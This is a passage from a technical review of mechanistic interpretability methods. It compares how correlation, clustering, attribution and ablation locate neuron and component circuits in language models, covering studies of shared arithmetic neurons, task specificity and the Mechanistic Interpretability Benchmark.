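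They then used these directions to swap information between tasks. Copying the answer from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, for example, should produce February. Copying from addition problems gave the predicted result at least 40% of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks, and about as often for months as the model normally answers correctly. Copying from a months question into an addition problem gave either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high in more than 60% of cases, and the model never answered with a month.

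To find the neurons responsible, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each layer 18 neuron's value vector $v_i$ lies in the answer directions:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert} .$$

This score is 1 if the neuron writes only in those directions and 0 if it writes in none of them. For addition, they used 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional stream, so a random vector would score about 0.06. With a cut-off of 0.4, they found 28 neurons for addition, 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All the month, weekday and hour neurons except one hour neuron were among the 28 addition neurons. They had learned the directions separately for each task, so this overlap comes from four separate searches. The attribution ranking by Shilov and colleagues, which recovered most of the addition and weekday neurons, also recovered 13 of the 16 month neurons and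 20 of the 26 hour neurons.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in the layer's MLP left accuracy at 86%, and most of the new errors were on problems with two large numbers. The 28 neurons also affected the answers in prompt templates that were not used to find them.

The neurons respond to the sum in repeating patterns. A neuron with a period of 10 has similar activations for 4, 14 and 24, while one with a period of 2 separates odd sums from even ones. Neurons with the same period write in the same few directions, and the clusters for different periods write in perpendicular directions. Each cluster narrows down the answer in a different way. When Feucht and colleagues removed only the two neurons that separate odd sums from even ones, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours. This account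 resembles the bag of heuristics, since "a neuron for answers with a certain remainder" and "a neuron with a repeating pattern" may describe the same neuron.

The calendar questions also show that a model can fail on a new form of question even when the shared neurons work correctly. Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example. Feucht and colleagues took months questions that the model had got wrong and copied their answer directions into addition problems. The model then gave the correct sum in 63% of cases. For those questions, it had added correctly but failed to convert a number such as 30 into a month. Someone who checked only the final answer would have wrongly attributed these errors to the addition neurons.

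The result covers only one model and questions that count forward. Feucht and colleagues did not test questions that need subtraction, such as "four months before July", or trace how later layers convert the sum into a month.

Sun found that Gemma's circuits for addition vary with the length of the numbers, but his problems were very different from those Feucht and Naganna used. Feucht's addition problems used numbers up to 100, and Naganna chose Llama models because they represent every number up to 999 as a single token. Sun's numbers had up to eight digits, and his circuits included the attention edges that bring the digits together. The findings may therefore be compatible, because a model could use the same neurons to add two numbers in any context and still need different edges to read long numbers.

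## Whether the methods agree, and whether the groups are specific to a task

A circuit for addition should contain mostly the same units on most addition problems, and removing it should harm addition more than it harms other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call these properties consistency and specificity. They tested five models of about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and found that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but not consistent.

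### Measuring consistency and specificity

The six tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating true-or-false expressions, indirect object identification (IOI, the "John and Mary" task), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects described in the prompt, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, Li and Subramani scored every unit with EAP-IG or RelP and kept the top 10%. Call this set $C_i$ for prompt $i$. The task's circuit $S_P$ consists of the units that appear in at least a share $P$ of these sets, and the main results use $P = 50\%$. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own set that belongs to the task's circuit:

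$$\mathrm{Reuse@}P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

They then set the circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. As a control, they removed a random set of units from outside the circuit, matched to it in size and mix of heads and MLP blocks. Their necessity score is the accuracy lost by removing the circuit minus the accuracy lost by removing the control, divided by the intact model's accuracy.

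To measure specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task $A$ loses when they remove the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 20 without each of the other five, the gap is 40 points. These are the results over all models and tasks:

| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Mean necessity | Mean specificity gap |
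|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The contrast between components and neurons also held when they replaced activations with means.

The contents of the component circuits help explain their lack of specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of them MLP blocks. Its addition circuit, as identified by EAP-IG, consists of about 24 MLP blocks and no attention heads. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would ruin performance on almost any task. The control is also supposed to have the same composition as the circuit, but only about two MLP blocks are left for it, so the necessity score for a circuit like this means little.

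The larger models have the same problem to a lesser degree. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of those were MLP blocks. The overlap is partly due to the 10% cutoff. With a 1% cutoff, the addition circuit was specific to addition in most models. Addition was also the only task with clearly specialised components. Removing only the components in its circuit that weren't also in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

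The evidence that neurons are specific to a task is stronger. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of the accuracy on the colour and science questions. Removing another task's circuit eliminated 26% to 31% of the accuracy on these tasks. So the neurons matter most to their own task, but removing them also does a fair amount of damage to other tasks.

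The circuits in this model range from about 170 neurons for hard science questions to 6,900 for colour questions, and the specificity test doesn't correct for size. The size difference may exaggerate the gap for colour questions, but it can't explain the gap for hard science questions, because their circuit is the smallest of the six.

IOI is an exception. Removing its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, perhaps because the choice of name depends mostly on attention. The original IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small consisted entirely of attention heads.

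Sparse autoencoder features don't solve the problem either. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition. The specificity gaps were almost the same, at 28.3% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. The feature circuits were much smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. *MIB* likewise found features no better than neurons for locating a variable that a model uses in a task, although it counts any coordinate of a hidden vector as a neuron.

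### When the attribution method changes the circuit

EAP-IG and RelP often identify different units as important. Their scores for components on the same prompt had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two sets of equal size with an index of 0.16 share about 28% of their members, far more than expected by chance.

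For components, changing the attribution method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap index of 0.56, much higher than the index for EAP-IG and RelP circuits on the same task. EAP-IG circuits also contained more MLP blocks than RelP circuits, which probably explains why removing EAP-IG circuits did much more damage than the control, while removing RelP circuits did only slightly more.

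Some of this disagreement may come from how Li and Subramani applied the methods. They computed RelP's gradient on the altered prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients along the path between the two prompts. A neuron that has levelled off on one prompt but not the other could therefore get different scores from the two methods, even without RelP's special treatment of attention and normalisation.

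The neuron circuits are more puzzling because the two methods found circuits that overlapped little but were about equally necessary and specific. The shared neurons might account for most of each circuit's effect. Or each method might find different members of a redundant group, like the six neurons that promote vowel words after "an". Removing only the shared neurons, then only the others, could distinguish these explanations.

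### A test across 46 tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether neuron groups are specific to a task, using more tasks and much larger models. They took 46 tasks from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks, and studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they used plain attribution patching to score the neurons on pairs of prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and kept the top-scoring 0.1%.

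They then replaced these neurons' activations during every other task with their values on the altered version of that task's prompt. These are the average drops in accuracy:

| Domain of the removed neurons | Number of tasks | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0% | 4.1% |
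| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Overall, accuracy fell by 25.9% within a domain and by 2.5% across domains. But formal reasoning accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, so it dominates the 25.9% figure. If each domain counted equally, the drop within a domain would be 19.1%.

This test avoids the problem of unequal circuit sizes because every task in a model contributes the same number of neurons. It is also harder to pass in one respect, because the removed neurons always came from a different task. For instance, the formal reasoning neurons had to matter across arithmetic, logic and code.

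Replacing activations with values from an altered prompt can make neurons look more specific to a task than they are, because neurons that are equally active on both prompts keep the same values. Han and colleagues report similar results with mean and zero ablation, so this effect probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out, because physical questions mention objects and materials while social questions mention people and feelings. In GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks, the important neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues argue that vocabulary alone would have separated the three kinds there too. This is some evidence against the vocabulary explanation, but GPT-2 is so much smaller that it may also represent the vocabulary less distinctly. Their direct controls for similarity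 between prompts are more relevant. With those controls, neuron overlap still carried additional information about the domain.

Both studies find that neurons can be specific to a kind of task, but this does not imply that the same neurons matter on every prompt. A neuron can rank in the top 0.1% for a task because it has a large effect on a minority of the task's prompts.

### Comparing ways to score neurons

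Shilov and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between scores based on activity and those based on attribution. In their smaller run, on a million prompts, they built communities using eight scores and ran the same causal tests on each set.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log probability | 9.9% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.0% |
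| Activation × gradient for the word that actually came next | 8.9% |
| Activation × gradient of the margin between the top two predictions | 8.7% |
| Gradient alone | 6.3% |
| Activation × length of the neuron's value vector | 2.7% |
| Activation alone | 2.7% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.5% |
| Shuffled communities, for comparison | 2.9% |

Every score with a gradient did at least twice as well as every score without one. Weighting a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector made almost no difference. So a score has to account for whether the direction in which a neuron writes to the residual stream affects the output, as well as how strongly it writes. The gradient measures this effect, which neuron A in the dog example lacks.

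The small differences among the first four scores mean less, because the causal tests measure changes to the model's own predictions. This favours scores based on the model's top prediction over one based on the word that actually came next in the text.

Gradients can still disagree with ablation. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compared the two in tiny transformers with 16 attention heads and 4 MLP blocks, trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. The gradient score measured how sharply the loss changes with a component's weights. On lists longer than those in training, the gradient ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking from ablating components one at a time for reversal, but only 0.27 for sorting.

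Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if they rank much higher by gradient than by ablation. For sorting, removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. The joint loss is at most about seven times what single ablations predict, because adding the average losses for just two components gives 6.2 points. Ye reports a factor of 14 because he compares the joint loss with the average loss for one component.

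These results are also weak evidence that the gradient was wrong. Removing the two most extreme bloats from the sorting models lowered performance by 25.4 points, compared with 13.9 for the two most extreme "hidden heroes", the components that gradients ranked too low. The gradient score ranked the bloats highly because they matter as a group, and single ablations missed them because they could replace one another. The study doesn't test EAP-IG or RelP, so it can't show how those methods perform in a large model.

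### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers can compare circuit methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which fixes the tasks, models and altered prompts, and includes some secret test prompts. Each method ranks components or edges, and the benchmark measures faithfulness for circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1% of the total.

The two main scores are both calculated from the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is ideal. If faithfulness were 1 at every size, CPR would be about 1 and CMD 0. If it were 3 at every size, CPR would be about 3 and CMD about 2. A circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does therefore gets a better CPR but a worse CMD.

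*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition on this benchmark. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.2 implies an average distance from 1 of at least 2.2. Both sets were built with the same attribution method, but presumably one favours edges with a positive effect and the other includes influential edges of either sign.

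The best method also depended on the score. Averaging the results of several attribution methods gave the strongest CPR scores. Another team found that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive in one sample of a task's prompts and negative in another. They kept edges whose sign stayed the same across resamples, used a more careful selection procedure, and got especially good CMD scores.

The latest leading result comes from Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*. Their method learns a score $s_j$ for each unit by gradient descent. At each training step, it draws a random circuit size $k$ and gives every unit a weight

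$$\alpha_j = \sigma(s_j + c_k),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to $k$. For scores of 2, 0 and −1 and a size of 1, the weights are about 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10. Each unit's output becomes a mixture, with a share $\alpha_j$ of its ordinary value and a share $1 - \alpha_j$ of its value on the altered prompt. The method then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because $k$ changes at every step, one training run produces a ranking for circuits of all sizes.

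In September 2026, this method led the benchmark's leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A CPR that high means that its circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favour of the right answer than the full model does. The method was trained to maximise this difference, which the benchmark also measures, so its high score is partly a result of that training. The score shows that the method is very good at finding units that promote the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence that those units explain the model's normal behaviour.

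Another problem, according to the same paper, is that half of the area under the curve comes from circuits with at least 50% of the units, while circuits with up to 1% contribute almost nothing. The paper's alternative measure, compactness, counts how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits more weight. The method also did well on that measure, including on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

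Neither CPR nor CMD tests specificity. A circuit made of MLP blocks that every task needs could score well on both.

### Why neurons rarely recur while communities do

Shilov and colleagues found communities that worked on thousands of new prompts. Much of the apparent conflict between this result and low reuse comes from differences in what each study counted.

A prompt's circuit in Li and Subramani contains about 23,000 to 35,000 neurons, so 3.9% reuse is still roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons. Shilov's search used only 150 neurons per prompt. A larger selection includes many neurons with small scores, whose ranks probably vary more from prompt to prompt.

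The circuit sizes for addition in Gemma 2 2B support this. With a 10% cutoff, the task's circuit has 851 neurons and each prompt's circuit has about 24,000, so reuse can't exceed 3.6%. With a 1% cutoff, the task's circuit has 348 neurons and each prompt's has about 2,400. Every neuron in the task's circuit appears in the circuits of at least half the prompts, so reuse must be at least 7%. A reuse of 7% is still low, but the cutoff clearly affects the result.

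The studies also group prompts differently. The community for vowel words after "an" passed its tests on only about 0.2% of the test prompts. If "predict the next word" counted as one task, this community would fall far below the 50% threshold. It recurs reliably only among prompts where the model has to choose a vowel word after "an".

The same could be true within a named task. Suppose a task mixes ten equally common computations, each with 100 neurons of its own and 20 that all ten share. Every prompt uses 120 neurons, but only the shared 20 appear on at least half of the prompts. Reuse is therefore 20/120, or about 17%, even though each computation uses the same neurons every time.

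If this explains the low reuse, more uniform tasks should have higher reuse. The circuit sizes in Gemma 2 2B imply a reuse of 14% to 29% for colour questions, which have one template and four possible answers, and under 1% for hard science questions, which cover many subjects. Addition fits less well, because its reuse is low even though it also has one template. This may be because some neurons matter only for certain answers. Arora and colleagues found neurons in Llama whose influence depended on the last digit of the answer. A neuron that matters for only one digit would appear on about a tenth of addition problems, too few to enter the task's circuit.

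The feature experiments give mixed evidence. For IOI in Gemma 2 2B, removing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name vastly less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. But a prompt's own top 10% contains roughly 1,100 to 3,100 features, so some of the extra damage may come from removing more features. Reuse for addition was about 41% with features and 4% with neurons. If the addition problems use different computations, many of the features that recur across them must do something else, such as represent the prompt's format.

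A direct test would divide a task into smaller computations and measure reuse again. Rai and colleagues did something similar by clustering examples before searching for circuits, but within a task their clusters usually did no better than random ones. Their circuits used edges between whole components, which may be too coarse to separate such computations. A better test would compare addition problems that share a last digit with random sets of the same size. Higher reuse only among the problems that share a digit would support the explanation. If reuse stayed low in both, interchangeable neurons or noisy attribution scores would be more likely causes.

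### The four methods compared

In practice, researchers often combine these methods, for example by using attribution to find a group and ablation to test it.

| Method | Input needed | Cost | Claim it can support | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Text with labels, or a second model for comparison | One forward pass per text scores every neuron | A neuron's activity tracks a property | Selects neurons that the model doesn't use |
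| Clustering | Text without labels, plus an output to score if it uses attribution | One pass per text, then comparisons between many pairs of neurons | Certain neurons tend to be active, or influential, on the same inputs | Groups neurons that share a topic but not a function |
| Attribution | Prompts and a chosen output, often with altered prompts | About one to ten backward passes per prompt score every neuron | A neuron probably influences that output | Selects different neurons when the formula or wording changes |
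| Ablation | A candidate group, test prompts, replacement values and a control group | At least one forward pass per prompt for every group tested | The model depends on the group, or the group is sufficient, on the tested inputs | Misses neurons that have backups, or causes damage through unnatural activations |
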